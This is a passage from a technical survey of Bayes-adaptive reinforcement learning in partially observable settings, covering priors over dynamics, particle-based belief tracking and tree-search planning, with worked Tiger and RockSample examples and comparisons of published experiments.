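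The theorem also fills a gap in the work of Ross and colleagues, who used tied counts in their experiments but whose theory covered only full tables. Tied counts satisfy the criterion if the prior holds that the tied probabilities are equal. This condition doesn't depend on the true probabilities, so the false tie in the RockSample example also satisfies it. The agent would then behave optimally for a prior that rules out the true sensor.

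### Continuous states and observations

A robot's position and its range readings are real numbers, so a table cannot list them. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Continuous POMDPs with Application to Robot Navigation* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2008) replaces the tables with formulas. The designer supplies one function that gives the next state from the current state, the action and random noise, and another that gives the observation. The noise is Gaussian, with unknown mean and covariance. For a robot moving in two dimensions, the motion noise has five unknown parameters: two for the mean and three for the covariance.

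The Normal-Wishart distribution represents the agent's belief about these numbers, as the Dirichlet does for a table row. Its parameters are an estimated mean, the number of samples behind that mean, and two quantities for the covariance. If the current mean is μ, based on ν samples, a new error x changes it to (νμ + x) ÷ (ν + 1). For example, if the designer expects no drift, with confidence equivalent to four trial moves, and the robot then lands 0.5 m beyond its target, the estimated drift becomes 0.1 m. The agent can compute x only if it knows where the robot was before and after the move, so with hidden states the belief is again a mixture, which Ross and colleagues approximate with particles. In a simulated navigation task, the robot soon performed about as well as if it had known the true model.

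This approach depends on the designer's formulas and on the noise being Gaussian. In the example, one rare wheel slip of 5 m moves the estimated drift to 1 m and greatly widens the estimated noise, so the robot then treats all its ordinary moves as unreliable.

A Gaussian process doesn't require choosing a formula. It is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to give similar outputs, so what the robot learns at one position carries over to nearby positions. According to *BADDr*, most Bayesian methods for continuous POMDPs use Gaussian processes, but these methods have other restrictions. Some keep only the most probable estimate, some assume that an observation is the state plus Gaussian noise, and some need access to the true state during learning.

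### Neural networks in place of counts

Neural networks can represent regularities that neither a table nor a short formula captures, but they make exact updating intractable. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the exact update of a belief over states and dynamics is tractable only if the set of models is finite or the prior has a convenient form, such as a Dirichlet. A prior over the weights of a neural network meets neither condition.

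BADDr (Bayes-Adaptive Deep Dropout Reinforcement Learning) approximates the posterior over models. Each particle consists of a state and a pair of networks. One network takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state. The other takes the state, the action and the next state and returns probabilities for the observation. Training uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen nodes. Gal and Ghahramani had shown that a network trained this way approximates a Bayesian posterior. If the agent switches off a different random set of nodes for each prediction, the variation among the predictions represents its uncertainty, and their average approximates the average over models.

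The designer supplies a way of sampling simulators, each a guess about how the environment works, instead of writing down prior counts. BADDr trains a network on each sampled simulator, using randomly chosen state-action pairs, and these networks form the prior. Because the simulators can produce unlimited data, only the networks' capacity limits this step.

After each real action and observation, every particle consistent with the observation has a hypothetical transition from s to s′. BADDr updates that particle's network weights by one step of gradient descent, which makes the transition and the observation slightly more probable. Particles assume different hidden states, so their weights diverge, just as the counts do in the exact update.

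The update criterion then holds only approximately. Dropout only approximates Bayesian inference, and retraining each network on the entire history, as a full update would require, would take far too much computation. With counts, a new reading also moves an estimate less when the estimate rests on more evidence, but a single gradient step lacks this property. For one adjustable probability, a gradient step of fixed size moves an estimate of 0.85 by the same amount whether it rests on 20 readings or 2,000. The theorem therefore gives BADDr no guarantee, and the case for the method rests on experiments.

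### What the dropout experiments found

Katt and colleagues first tried BADDr on small problems where counts already work well. In Tiger, the agent with tables of counts learned faster at first, and BADDr needed about twice as much data to reach the same return. The networks do not reduce the number of parameters here, because each uses three layers of 32 nodes, and so more than a thousand weights, to learn a sensor that four counts describe. On a road with three lanes, the two methods did equally well.

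In Collision Avoidance, BADDr did slightly worse than the factored model with counts. The prior in that problem has low uncertainty about the plane's sensor and high uncertainty about the obstacle. A designer can express this directly with large counts for the sensor and small counts for the obstacle, but dropout networks don't allow this control. When Katt and colleagues gave the factored model equally uncertain counts for both, it did worse than BADDr. The factored model also had the correct network from the start.

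BADDr is meant for larger problems. With nine lanes, where the factored model does not fit in memory, it used networks with three layers of 256 nodes and nearly matched a planner that knew the true dynamics. It needed about as much data as on the three-lane road. It only had to learn the speed of the traffic in each lane. The prior put the chance that a car comes one cell closer at 0.5 in every lane, while the true values ran from 0.1 to 0.9. In the grid problem, BADDr again came close to the planner that knew the true dynamics on boards of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 cells.

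These results show that the networks can store the dynamics of very large problems, but they are weaker evidence about learning. In the grid, the agent knew the observation probabilities, and its simulator already had the correct rotations. The agent only had to learn how far a "forward" action moves it, which is a single fact even on the largest board. Outside Tiger, BADDr also started from one trained network instead of a collection, so its initial uncertainty about the dynamics came entirely from dropout.

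Katt and colleagues also compared BADDr with DPFRL, a non-Bayesian neural method that learns its own way of summarising the history. The table gives the number of episodes each method took to reach the same return:

| Problem | DPFRL | BADDr | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 20,000 | 400 | 50 |
| Collision Avoidance | 600,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Road, three lanes | 20,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Road, nine lanes | 8,000 | 200 | 40 |
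| Grid, 8 × 8 | 5,950 | 50 | 119 |
| Grid, 16 × 16 | 13,000 | 50 | 260 |

Much of the difference comes from the prior. DPFRL started without prior knowledge, so in Tiger it opened doors at random at first and got a return of about −40 per episode. In the road problem, it needed thousands of episodes to reach the return that BADDr got in its first episode. The ratios therefore combine the benefits of a good simulator and a belief over models. Pre-training DPFRL on the same simulators would have separated the two.

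BADDr took somewhat longer to run than the methods with tables, but each run finished within a day on ordinary processors. Katt and colleagues also found that updating the networks works much better than keeping a fixed set and only changing how much weight the belief gives each one.

### Distributions over neural models since 2025

Recent work on learned dynamics mostly assumes visible states, which avoids the mixture over state sequences. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a full posterior over the dynamics parameters as part of the agent's state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses Dirichlet counts for discrete states. For continuous states, it trains N neural networks, gives each a probability of 1/N, and after every step multiplies each probability by a measure of how well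 that network predicted the result. This gives a distribution over only N models, which stay fixed, so if all of them are wrong, the agent can only find the least wrong one.

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, study agents that learn from recorded data and cannot experiment. They also consider exact inference over network weights intractable and use an ensemble of learned models. For each state and action, they keep the k models that predict the lowest future return q, and weight each in proportion to exp(−q/λ). If three models predict 4, 6 and 10 and λ is 2, their weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. With k = 1, they use only the most pessimistic model.

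This method keeps a distribution over models, but it weights each model by how bad its predicted outcomes are for the agent, not by how well it fits the data. The method uses the data earlier, to train the networks. The result is therefore closer to a compromise between a prior and a worst case than to a Bayesian belief. That may suit an agent that cannot correct its mistakes by trying things out, but it gives up a Bayes-optimal policy's incentive to explore.

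### Priors from a language model

Methods based on counts, networks and simulators all require someone to write down a prior. Large language models have learned a lot about how doors, keys and grids behave, and by 2024 researchers were using them to write the dynamics as computer programs, mostly for problems with visible states. POMDP Coder (2025) extended this to problems with hidden states, but it requires the true states after each episode. In May 2026, Six, Panse and colleagues removed that requirement with Pinductor, described in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*.

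Pinductor gives a language model a description of the task, a list of the state's features, and ten recorded episodes without the hidden states. The language model writes a program for the initial state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. To score the program, Pinductor samples a set of possible initial states, moves them forward with the recorded actions, and compares the predicted observations with the real ones. The programs usually predict a single observation with certainty, so one wrong detail would give a real observation a probability of zero. Pinductor avoids this with a likelihood that falls gradually as the prediction gets further from the observation. It then sends the score and the worst mismatches to the language model, which revises the program, and repeats the scoring and revision.

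The search produces many candidate programs, but the agent plans with only one. After the last round, Pinductor picks one at random from those whose scores lie within one standard deviation of the best. During an episode, the agent's belief covers the hidden state but not the dynamics. Pinductor can revise the program between episodes, but the planner assigns no value to actions that would reveal which candidate is right. In Bayes-adaptive terms, the language model supplies the prior and the search reduces it to a single estimate.

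The single estimate often works well. Six and colleagues tested Pinductor on five small navigation tasks, on MineSweeper, and on a block-stacking problem called Block. Without seeing the hidden states, Pinductor did about as well as POMDP Coder on the navigation tasks. On easy MineSweeper, it earned 0.68 on average and POMDP Coder 0.72, and both won 67% of games. With three episodes of its own, Pinductor was comparable to DreamerV3, a leading neural method that had the same recorded episodes and a thousand of its own. Pinductor was ahead on two tasks, behind on two, and within 0.06 on the others. On two of the navigation tasks, Lava and Four Rooms, programs from a single request, without repeated revision, won 8% and 5% of episodes, compared with 83% and 80% for the full system.

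On Block, Pinductor won 60% of episodes and POMDP Coder won all of them. Even when given the true dynamics, Pinductor's belief tracking and planner earned less reward than POMDP Coder, so part of the gap comes from inferring the hidden state. Six and colleagues traced the rest to one rule, which determines what the gripper does at the end of the row. The recorded episodes do not show which version of the rule is correct, and later episodes did not reliably correct a wrong guess. An agent with a distribution over programs that gave both versions some probability could see the value of moving the gripper to the end of the row once to find out.

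The language model's variability could supply such a distribution. When Six and colleagues sent the same request about Block 50 times, 36% of the replies were exactly correct, and the first three were all different. They regard this variation as unwanted, but a designer could also treat the replies as samples from a prior over models, weight each by how well it explains the observations, and plan with the whole list as an ordinary POMDP.

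A language model is a less reliable source for numerical parameters. In preliminary tests on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both language-model systems did poorly, although some programs had a sensible form for the equations of motion. Six and colleagues suspect that fitting the parameters was the difficulty. Counts and Normal-Wishart distributions are good at this, so a program with unknown parameters and a prior over them would combine the strengths of both approaches. Stronger language models gave better results, and performance fell when Six and colleagues withheld information about what the objects in the environment were.

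## Tracking the belief with a limited number of samples

Tied counts and networks of features make each augmented state smaller, but the exact belief can still need a separate augmented state for almost every sequence of hidden states that fits the observations. Practical agents therefore keep only K augmented states, called particles, and use them in place of the exact belief. The methods differ in how they choose the K particles after each action and observation.

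### Which augmented states to keep

Ross, Pineau and colleagues compare three methods in their 2011 paper. The simplest is Monte Carlo sampling. To produce each of the K particles, the agent draws an augmented state (s, φ, ψ) from the old belief, draws a next state s′ in proportion to Tφ(s, a, s′) × Oψ(s′, a, o), and adds one to the matching counts in φ and ψ. Each particle then has probability 1/K.

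The Most Probable method runs the exact update on the current particles, keeps the K augmented states with the highest probability, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. This choice of K states minimizes the sum of the absolute differences in probability between the new belief and the result of the exact update. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, replacing the exact result with the new belief changes the best expected return by at most R ÷ (1 − γ) times that sum.

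The Weighted Distance method also starts with the exact update, but it is designed to preserve the value of the belief. It first keeps the most probable state, then repeatedly adds the state with the highest product of probability and distance from the nearest state already kept. For two augmented states with the same hidden state, the distance is the bound that Ross and colleagues derived for capping the counts. This bound limits how much the expected return of any plan can differ between the two states. If the hidden states differ, the distance is a constant larger than that bound can ever be.

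In the Tiger problem with prior counts (5, 3, 3, 5), suppose the agent hears "left" twice, opens a door, and hears "left" three times about the next tiger. It has tracked the belief exactly so far and now has room for only two particles:

| Tiger now | Counts | Exact belief | Most Probable | Weighted Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | (10, 3, 3, 5) | 0.592 | 0.766 | 0.821 |
| left | (8, 3, 5, 5) | 0.181 | 0.234 | – |
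| right | (7, 3, 6, 5) | 0.129 | – | 0.179 |
| right | (5, 3, 8, 5) | 0.099 | – | – |

The Most Probable method keeps two explanations that both put the tiger on the left, so the agent becomes certain of it and opens the right-hand door, which is worth about −15 under the exact belief. Weighted Distance keeps one explanation for each side because, with a discount factor of 0.95, its distance between the two positions of the tiger is about 140 times its distance between the two sets of counts for "left". Its belief in "left" is 0.82, close to the exact 0.77, and the agent goes on listening. An agent that cuts its list of explanations after every reading avoids this mistake, because it drops the less likely counts early, while both positions are still on the list.

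In *BADDr*, Katt and colleagues update the belief by rejection sampling. The agent draws a particle, simulates the real action with that particle's dynamics, and compares the simulated observation with the real one. If they match, the agent updates the particle's parameters and adds it to the new belief. Otherwise it discards the attempt, and it repeats the process until the new belief has K particles. Particles that predict the observation well are accepted more often, so the new set follows Bayes' rule without the agent calculating a probability.

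The average number of attempts per accepted particle is 1 divided by the probability of the observation. With a sensor known to be 85% accurate and a belief of 0.85 in "left", a "right" reading has probability 0.255, so 1,000 particles take about 3,900 attempts. If there are a thousand equally likely observations, they take about a million attempts. *Generalized Object Search* (2023) notes that exact matching depletes the particles when the observations are numerous or continuous, and describes weighted particles as the usual solution.

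Importance sampling moves every particle forward, weights it by the probability of the real observation, and then draws K particles in proportion to their weights. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) explains that this requires the observation probabilities, while rejection sampling needs only a simulator. Count tables supply those probabilities directly, as the ratios Oψ.

### The 2011 comparison

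Ross and colleagues tested their three methods with the same planner, which looks a fixed number of steps ahead. They measured the return and, on Tiger and Follow, how far the believed dynamics were from the true ones.

| | Tiger | Follow | RockSample, 3 × 3 board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown dynamics | sensor accuracy | how two people move | sensor accuracy at each distance |
| Runs of 100 episodes | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
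| Most Probable | 2 particles | 64 | 16 |
| Weighted Distance | 2 particles | 16 | 16 |
| Monte Carlo | 64 particles | 64 | not tested |
| Best result | Most Probable and Weighted Distance, about equal | Weighted Distance | Most Probable |
| Time per action | Most Probable slightly faster than Weighted Distance | Weighted Distance fastest | not compared |

On Tiger, every method took less than 20 milliseconds per action. With two particles each, the selective methods did much better than Monte Carlo sampling with 64. On Follow, every method took less than 200 milliseconds, and Weighted Distance was well ahead in both return and accuracy. Weighted Distance was fast because it used fewer particles. A person can move in five ways, so an update of 16 particles produces at most 80 candidates, compared with 320 for 64 particles, and the planner runs up to 930 such updates for every action. Ross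 and colleagues did not report results on Follow with the same number of particles for each method, so the comparison does not separate the quality of the method from the number of particles.

Ross and colleagues dropped Monte Carlo sampling for RockSample because it did poorly on the other two problems. The Most Probable method beat Weighted Distance, so they used it for the remaining RockSample tests, including those with bad priors. They do not explain the reversal. One possible reason is that Weighted Distance treats all pairs of different hidden states as equally far apart, so it keeps samples with unlikely rock qualities even when those qualities no longer affect the plan, such as the quality of a rock the robot has already sampled.

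Monte Carlo sampling may have done badly because the rule, as Ross and colleagues print it, never gives more weight to particles under which the observation was more likely. When the agent listens, the tiger stays where it is, so the sampled s′ always has the tiger on the same side as before. The reading then changes the counts but, apart from random variation, not the belief about where the tiger is. In Follow, the robot could never use a person's movements to work out which person it was following. A correct version draws each particle in proportion to its probability times the probability it gave the observation, as importance and rejection sampling both do in effect. If the experiments used the printed rule, their results are evidence against that rule rather than Monte Carlo sampling in general.

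### Why fixed models collapse

A simpler kind of particle holds one complete model that never changes, and the agent only adjusts the particle's weight as observations arrive. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* does this for visible states. Katt and colleagues point out in *BADDr* that the true model is usually not among the sampled ones, and that reweighting then leads to a degenerate belief, in which most weights approach zero.

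Suppose the Tiger sensor is 85% accurate, but the agent considers only 80% and 70% as possible accuracies, and a lamp shows it which readings were correct. After 200 readings, of which 170 are correct, the 80% candidate is about 38,000 times as likely as the 70% one. The agent is almost certain of a wrong value, and more data will make it more certain. An agent with prior counts of (5, 3) would estimate 84% from the same readings.

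Katt and colleagues tested this on the full Tiger problem by removing the gradient step that normally updates the networks in each particle. Both versions improved as they added models to the prior, but 128 models that were only reweighted did about as well as 8 that were also updated. The difference in the number of models needed is likely to be larger in other problems, since Tiger has only two unknown probabilities. Covering each with ten candidate values takes 100 fixed models, while covering the six sensor accuracies in RockSample the same way would take a million. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) cites a 2008 result that the number of particles needed to prevent the weights from collapsing grows exponentially with the dimension of the state. The unknown parameters in a Bayes-adaptive POMDP add to that dimension because they are part of the state.

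A common measure of collapse is the effective sample size, 1 ÷ Σw², where w is the normalised weight of each particle. It equals K when all K weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give 2.8, so the four particles are equivalent to slightly fewer than three equally weighted ones.

Resampling restores equal weights by copying heavy particles and dropping light ones, but it doesn't create new information. *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that resampling too often causes impoverishment, in which the particles lose diversity and no longer cover the possible states.

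Resampling is especially harmful for anything that never changes within a particle, such as the network of features in a factored model. Suppose half the particles have one network, half have another, and the observations don't help distinguish them. The belief should stay at 50% for each, but drawing K particles with replacement after every step changes the proportions at random. By a standard formula from population genetics, one network disappears after about 1.4 × K steps on average, or about 1,400 steps with 1,000 particles. After that, no observation can bring the lost network back. Many filters therefore resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold.

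### Updating and refreshing the particles

The first remedy is to keep counts inside each particle. Copies of a particle soon differ, because the agent samples a different hidden state for each and so adds to different counts. The set can also reach models that no initial particle contained, which explains how 8 updated models could match 128 fixed ones.

Updating does not correct errors about earlier events, however. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* notes that every new particle still descends from the surviving ones, so losses accumulate over an episode. If the agent resamples after every step, all K particles share a single ancestor about 2K steps back when the weights are equal, and a more recent one when they are not. The particles therefore agree on everything that happened before that point. If the shared ancestor has an early tiger on the left when it was really on the right, every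 particle has the wrong counts for that episode. A few wrong counts matter little among thousands, but early mistakes also affect how the agent interprets later readings.

Drawing replacements from the current particles does not help. *Unsupervised Active Visual Search with Monte Carlo planning under Uncertain Detections* (2023) describes this problem in an agent searching for an object that could be anywhere. Locations that survive one update are more likely to supply the replacements for the next, so the belief can become confined to part of the space and permanently lose valid locations.

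Katt and colleagues avoid this in their 2018 work on factored POMDPs, because reinvigoration builds new particles from the entire history instead of from the surviving particles. Each new particle needs a sequence of hidden states that fits that history. To find one, the procedure works backwards through the history, computing how well each state explains everything that came later, and then samples the states forwards using those numbers. Guessing whole sequences and discarding those that do not fit would fail almost every time.

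Katt and colleagues argue that the new particles converge to the exact posterior. This holds if the agent samples the hidden states using probabilities drawn from the model's Dirichlet distributions. If it uses the average probabilities instead, the particles converge only to an approximation. Katt and colleagues do not make clear which they used.

The experiments show the value of refreshing more clearly than the theory does. In both Factored Tiger and Collision Avoidance, the agent that did not refresh settled on a wrong network. In Collision Avoidance, it did no better than the agent with full tables, despite the advantage of a factored model. Each refresh has to process the whole history, so an agent can refresh only occasionally.

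Six and colleagues use a similar repair in Pinductor. When the particles' total weight after an observation drops below K, the system generates new hidden states that fit the recorded actions and observations.

### Sampling one part and calculating the rest

Some parts of a belief have an exact formula once the other parts are fixed. A Rao-Blackwellised filter samples only those other parts and stores in each particle a complete distribution over the rest. The Rao-Blackwell theorem implies that replacing random draws with an exact average never increases the variance of an estimate. A filter whose particles store Dirichlet counts already works this way, since it samples the hidden states and keeps the distribution over the dynamics in closed form.

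Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, apply the idea to a simulated robot that searches a building for victims while mapping it. Each particle contains one possible path of the robot. Given that path, the landmark locations are independent, so a separate Kalman filter can track each one by updating the mean and covariance of a Gaussian distribution. The particle also stores, for each landmark, the probability that a victim is there.

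Ten such particles gave a lower error in the robot's position and map than 10,000 ordinary ones, and 50 were enough for nearly the best accuracy. Each particle took longer to update because it maintained a filter for every landmark, but reaching a given accuracy took much less computation overall. The method covers only hidden states. The map is unknown and fixed, much like unknown dynamics, but the robot knows the probabilities that govern its movements and sensors.

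Unknown dynamics require the opposite division when the states are continuous. *Rao-Blackwellized Stein Gradient Descent for Joint State-Parameter Estimation* (Banitalebi Dehkordi, Mejari and Piga, 2026) uses particles for the parameters, including the amount of measurement noise, and gives each particle a Kalman filter for the state. Standard filters of this type add random noise to the parameters at every step to keep the particles different. Too much noise scatters them into improbable values, and too little leaves them bunched together. This filter instead moves the particles along a gradient towards more probable parameters and uses a repelling term to keep them apart. It was tested on a bioreactor, a pendulum and a system with a neural network inside its dynamics. The filter estimates but does not plan, and it relies on a Gaussian approximation for the state, which would suit a continuous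 state such as a robot's position better than a discrete one such as which of two doors hides a tiger.

SMC² drops the Gaussian approximation by giving each sampled set of parameters its own particle filter for the states. *Sequential Bayesian parameter-state estimation in dynamical systems with noisy and incomplete observations* (2025) describes it as a way to avoid the severe collapse that results from simply adding the parameters to the state. With 200 sets of parameters and 500 states for each, SMC² needs 100,000 particles. The paper also warns against using one filter for the states and another for the parameters. That design needs less computation, but it loses the dependence between the two, as the Tiger example with separate beliefs did.

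### Choosing K

One way to choose the number of particles is to start from the least likely explanation that the agent must not miss. If an explanation has probability p, a random sample of about 3 ÷ p particles has a 95% chance of including it. An explanation with a probability of 1% therefore needs about 300 particles, and one with 0.1% needs about 3,000. The selective methods need far fewer because they don't keep duplicates, but they always drop an explanation that ranks too low, even if later evidence would have favoured it.

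Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, prove a bound on an agent's total loss. The part of the bound due to using K particles is proportional to 1 ÷ K^(1/(2κ)), where κ is a constant from the analysis of the filter. Halving that part takes four times as many particles if κ is 1 and sixteen times as many if κ is 2. But the particles represent only hidden states, not different possible models of the dynamics. The agent fits a single model by maximum likelihood and keeps it fixed for periods that double in length.

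Their proof also assumes that the hidden state depends less and less on its past, so that old errors in the belief fade. Fixed dynamics and accumulated counts always depend on their past, so the bound does not apply to particles that include them. Other guarantees, such as the one in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, require a limit on how much more likely an observation can be in one state than in another. Lee and colleagues point out that it is extremely hard to keep the weights within bounds when the state has many dimensions.

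A designer can draw test environments from the prior, run the agent with K particles and again with 4K, and increase K until the return stops improving. The test needs several random seeds, because a filter that usually works can still collapse in some runs, as the Factored Tiger agent's did.

### Warning signs during a run

Counting the distinct particles is the most direct check. The effective sample size can mislead because it returns to K immediately after resampling, even if all K particles are copies of one. It is better to measure it before resampling and count the distinct particles afterwards. The parts of a particle that never change, such as its network, need a separate count, because a thousand particles with different states may all contain the same network.

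With rejection sampling, the agent should record the number of attempts per accepted particle. A consistently high number means there are too many possible observations for exact matching, and importance sampling or a coarser description of the observations will help. A sudden rise suggests that the particles no longer describe the environment. In the extreme case, no particle can produce the real observation, which *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* notes can also happen in standard particle filters. The sampling loop then never ends, so the agent needs a limit on attempts and a way to refresh the particles.

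In importance sampling, the total weight before rescaling also estimates, without extra computation, the probability that the current belief assigned to the real observation. Katt and colleagues add up the logarithms of these totals and refresh the particles when the sum drops below a threshold. Because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, the sum falls even when the belief is perfect, so a fixed threshold eventually triggers a refresh in every run.

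Comparing the sum with its expected value gives a clearer warning. Suppose the agent is sure where the tiger is and believes that its sensor is 85% accurate. The expected sum over 100 readings is then about −42, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the sensor has worn down to 65%, the sum will be about −77. When the gap is that large, the agent should refresh its particles. If new particles built from the whole history predict no better, the model itself is probably missing something, such as the sensor's wear.

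## Choosing actions under the combined belief

An agent with a set of particles must still use them to choose an action. In principle, it maximises the same V as in an ordinary POMDP, with augmented states in place of states. Because the belief also covers the dynamics, an action can raise the agent's expected return even if it only provides information about the dynamics.

### What a test is worth

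In the earlier choice between actions A and B, A yields 10 under model 1 and −10 under model 2, B yields 2 under both, and the prior puts 90% on model 1. Suppose the agent can first run a test that reveals the true model but deducts 1 from its reward. If it acts at once, it picks A and expects 8. If it tests first, it picks A under model 1 and B under model 2, and expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 − 1 = 8.2. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore tests first. Before the deduction, the information raises the expected reward from 8 to 9.2, so testing is optimal for any deduction up to 1.2.

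If the agent assigns probability p to model 1, testing first is worth 8p + 1. This is more than either A or B is worth when p is between 0.125 and about 0.917. Outside this range, the result would change the agent's choice too rarely to justify the test. The gain is largest at p = 0.6, where A and B are equally good and testing adds 3.8.

Two common shortcuts never run the test. Posterior sampling draws one model from the belief and acts as if it were true, so testing appears to lose 1 and reveal nothing new. It draws model 1 and picks A with probability 0.9, and otherwise picks B, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. Planning with the average model merges the two models into one in which A randomly gives 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. In that merged model, the test result doesn't help predict A's reward, so testing first appears to be worth 7, and the agent picks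 A.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives a more extreme example. One of k ordinary actions, unknown to the agent, gives a reward of 1. A special action gives at most ½, but its reward identifies that ordinary action. Posterior sampling never picks the special action, because it is not the best action under any model, so it tries the ordinary actions one by one. With 100 ordinary actions, it takes 50.5 tries on average to find the right one, while an agent that starts with the special action loses less than 1 in total reward.

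### Looking ahead a fixed number of steps

The lookahead planner of Ross and colleagues searches the full tree of beliefs to depth D and scores the beliefs at that depth by their best immediate reward. It accounts for what the agent would learn from an action because it updates the counts at each step of the search.

A depth of one is enough for the test example. The best immediate reward is 10 after the result "model 1" and 2 after "model 2", so the planner computes a value of 8.2 for the test. However, the planner misses any benefit of information that takes more than D steps to arrive.

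Suppose the Tiger agent with prior counts (5, 3, 3, 5) can also wait for zero reward. Even after seven readings that agree, its belief that the tiger is behind the indicated door is only 0.902, and opening the other door has an expected reward of −0.8. A lookahead of up to seven steps finds no plan better than waiting, so the agent waits forever. It never learns that the sensor is 85% accurate, which would make listening and opening doors worth about 19.4. This failure does not appear in the standard Tiger problem because there is no zero-reward action. An unsure agent there listens because listening has the best immediate reward.

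### Tree search on augmented states

A deeper search has to be selective, because the full tree has (|A| × |Ω|)^D beliefs at the bottom. POMCP, which Silver and Veness published in 2010, samples paths through the tree and returns more often to the promising ones. In 2017, Katt and colleagues extended it to unknown dynamics under the name BA-POMCP. Before each real action, the agent runs many simulations, each as follows:

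1. Draw one augmented state (s, φ, ψ) from the particles and copy it, so that the simulation leaves the belief unchanged.
2. At the current point in the tree, choose the action with the highest score Q + c × √(ln(N + 1) ÷ n). Q is the average return from this action here so far, n is how often the search has tried it here, N is how often the search has visited this point, and c is a constant.
3. Draw the probabilities for this state and action from the Dirichlet distributions that the copied counts define, and use them to draw a next state and an observation.
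4. Add one to the matching counts in the copy.
5. Follow the branch for that action and observation. If it already exists in the tree, return to step 2.
6. Otherwise, add it to the tree and finish the simulation with a simple default policy, such as random actions.
7. Pass the discounted return back up the path, updating Q and the numbers of tries at each point.

When the time or simulation budget runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value at the root of the tree. It then updates its particles with the real observation and builds a new tree.

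The score in step 2 favours actions that have done well and actions that the search has rarely tried. Step 4 accounts for the value of learning, because later steps of a simulation use counts that earlier steps have changed. An action that improves later choices therefore gets a higher average.

The averages are noisy. In the test example, a single simulated return has a standard deviation of 6 for action A and 2.4 for testing first. The search needs about 4,000 simulations of each before the gap between 8.2 and 8 is twice its standard error. Choosing the worse option would lose only 0.2 on average, but an agent with little time will often miss small gains from information.

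Most of the computing time goes into copying counts and drawing probabilities. On the six-computer network, step 1 copies 55,744 counts, and a simulation of 20 steps changes at most 40 of them. Katt and colleagues propose three ways to save time:

- *Root sampling of the model.* The simulation draws a complete model from the particle's counts at the start and uses it to the end. It skips step 4, so it needs no copy, and it can put off drawing each row until it needs that row.
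- *Expected models.* Step 3 uses the count ratios Tφ and Oψ directly instead of drawing probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution. The simulation still updates the counts.
- *Linking states.* Particles share one table of counts and store only their own changes, which saves time as well as memory, because only the list of changes needs copying. When the list becomes too long (more than 30 entries in the experiments), the program merges it into a new table.

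### Why one model per simulation gives the same answer

Although the counts no longer change during a simulation, root sampling still captures learning through which simulations reach each part of the tree.

For example, a sensor might have counts (5, 3) for correct and wrong readings. Each simulation draws an accuracy from the Beta distribution and keeps it. The first reading is correct in 62.5% of simulations, which tend to be the ones that drew a high accuracy. Among these, the second reading is correct 66.7% of the time, or 6/9, the same probability the agent would get by adding one to the count of correct readings.

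Katt and colleagues prove that the two versions generate every history with the same probability. Averaging the probability of a simulated history over the Dirichlet distribution gives a product of the policy's action probabilities and, for each state-action pair, the ratio of the Dirichlet's normalising constants before and after the simulated events. One more event multiplies this product by that event's count divided by the total of its row. The version with expected probabilities uses the same fraction, so the result follows by induction. The averages in the tree therefore converge to the same values, and with a large enough c they come arbitrarily close to the optimal values of the Bayes-adaptive POMDP as the number of simulations grows. The guarantee takes the belief as given, so it doesn't cover errors in the particles.

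Posterior sampling also draws a model, but only one for the whole plan, so every simulated future uses the same dynamics. Root sampling draws a new model for each simulation and pools the results in one tree. The policy in the tree can depend only on actions and observations, not on the model drawn. In the test example, 90% of simulations draw model 1 and 10% draw model 2, and the search can choose different actions for the two models only after the simulated test result distinguishes them.

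The proof covers root sampling and expected models separately, so a program that combines them needs care. If a simulation kept its particle's average probabilities fixed throughout, it would not learn from its observations, and the probability of two correct readings in a row would be 0.391 instead of 0.417.

### Tree search on Tiger and the computer network

In their 2017 experiments, Katt and colleagues first tested whether the savings made the policies worse. On Tiger, the agent started with the (5, 3) prior for its hearing and planned with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 simulations per action. They averaged the results over 10,000 runs of 100 episodes each. Variants with the same number of simulations performed alike, so the learning curves formed three distinct clusters. More simulations gave better returns, and every variant improved with experience.

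The constant c probably explains part of the difference between clusters. Katt and colleagues set it to the horizon times the range of rewards, which is 20 × 110 = 2,200 for Tiger. After 100 simulations spread evenly over three actions, the second term of the score is about 800 for each action, while the immediate rewards for listening and opening a door differ by about 44 when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The search therefore tries all the actions about equally often, and its averages include many returns from bad choices. After 10,000 simulations, the term falls to about 115.

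Katt and colleagues then measured how large a network the agent could handle with 1,000 simulations in at most five seconds per action. Plain BA-POMCP took less than half a second per action on the smallest network but more than four seconds with 200,000 counts. Each saving alone made the search about twice as fast. With savings combined, the search could handle up to 5 million counts, about the size of a nine-computer network.

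The last experiment compared the tree search with the lookahead planner of Ross and colleagues. On Tiger, most methods were nearly optimal with half a second per action, and BA-POMCP did consistently better than lookahead. Root sampling made the search slightly slower, because Tiger has so few counts that copying them already took almost no time.

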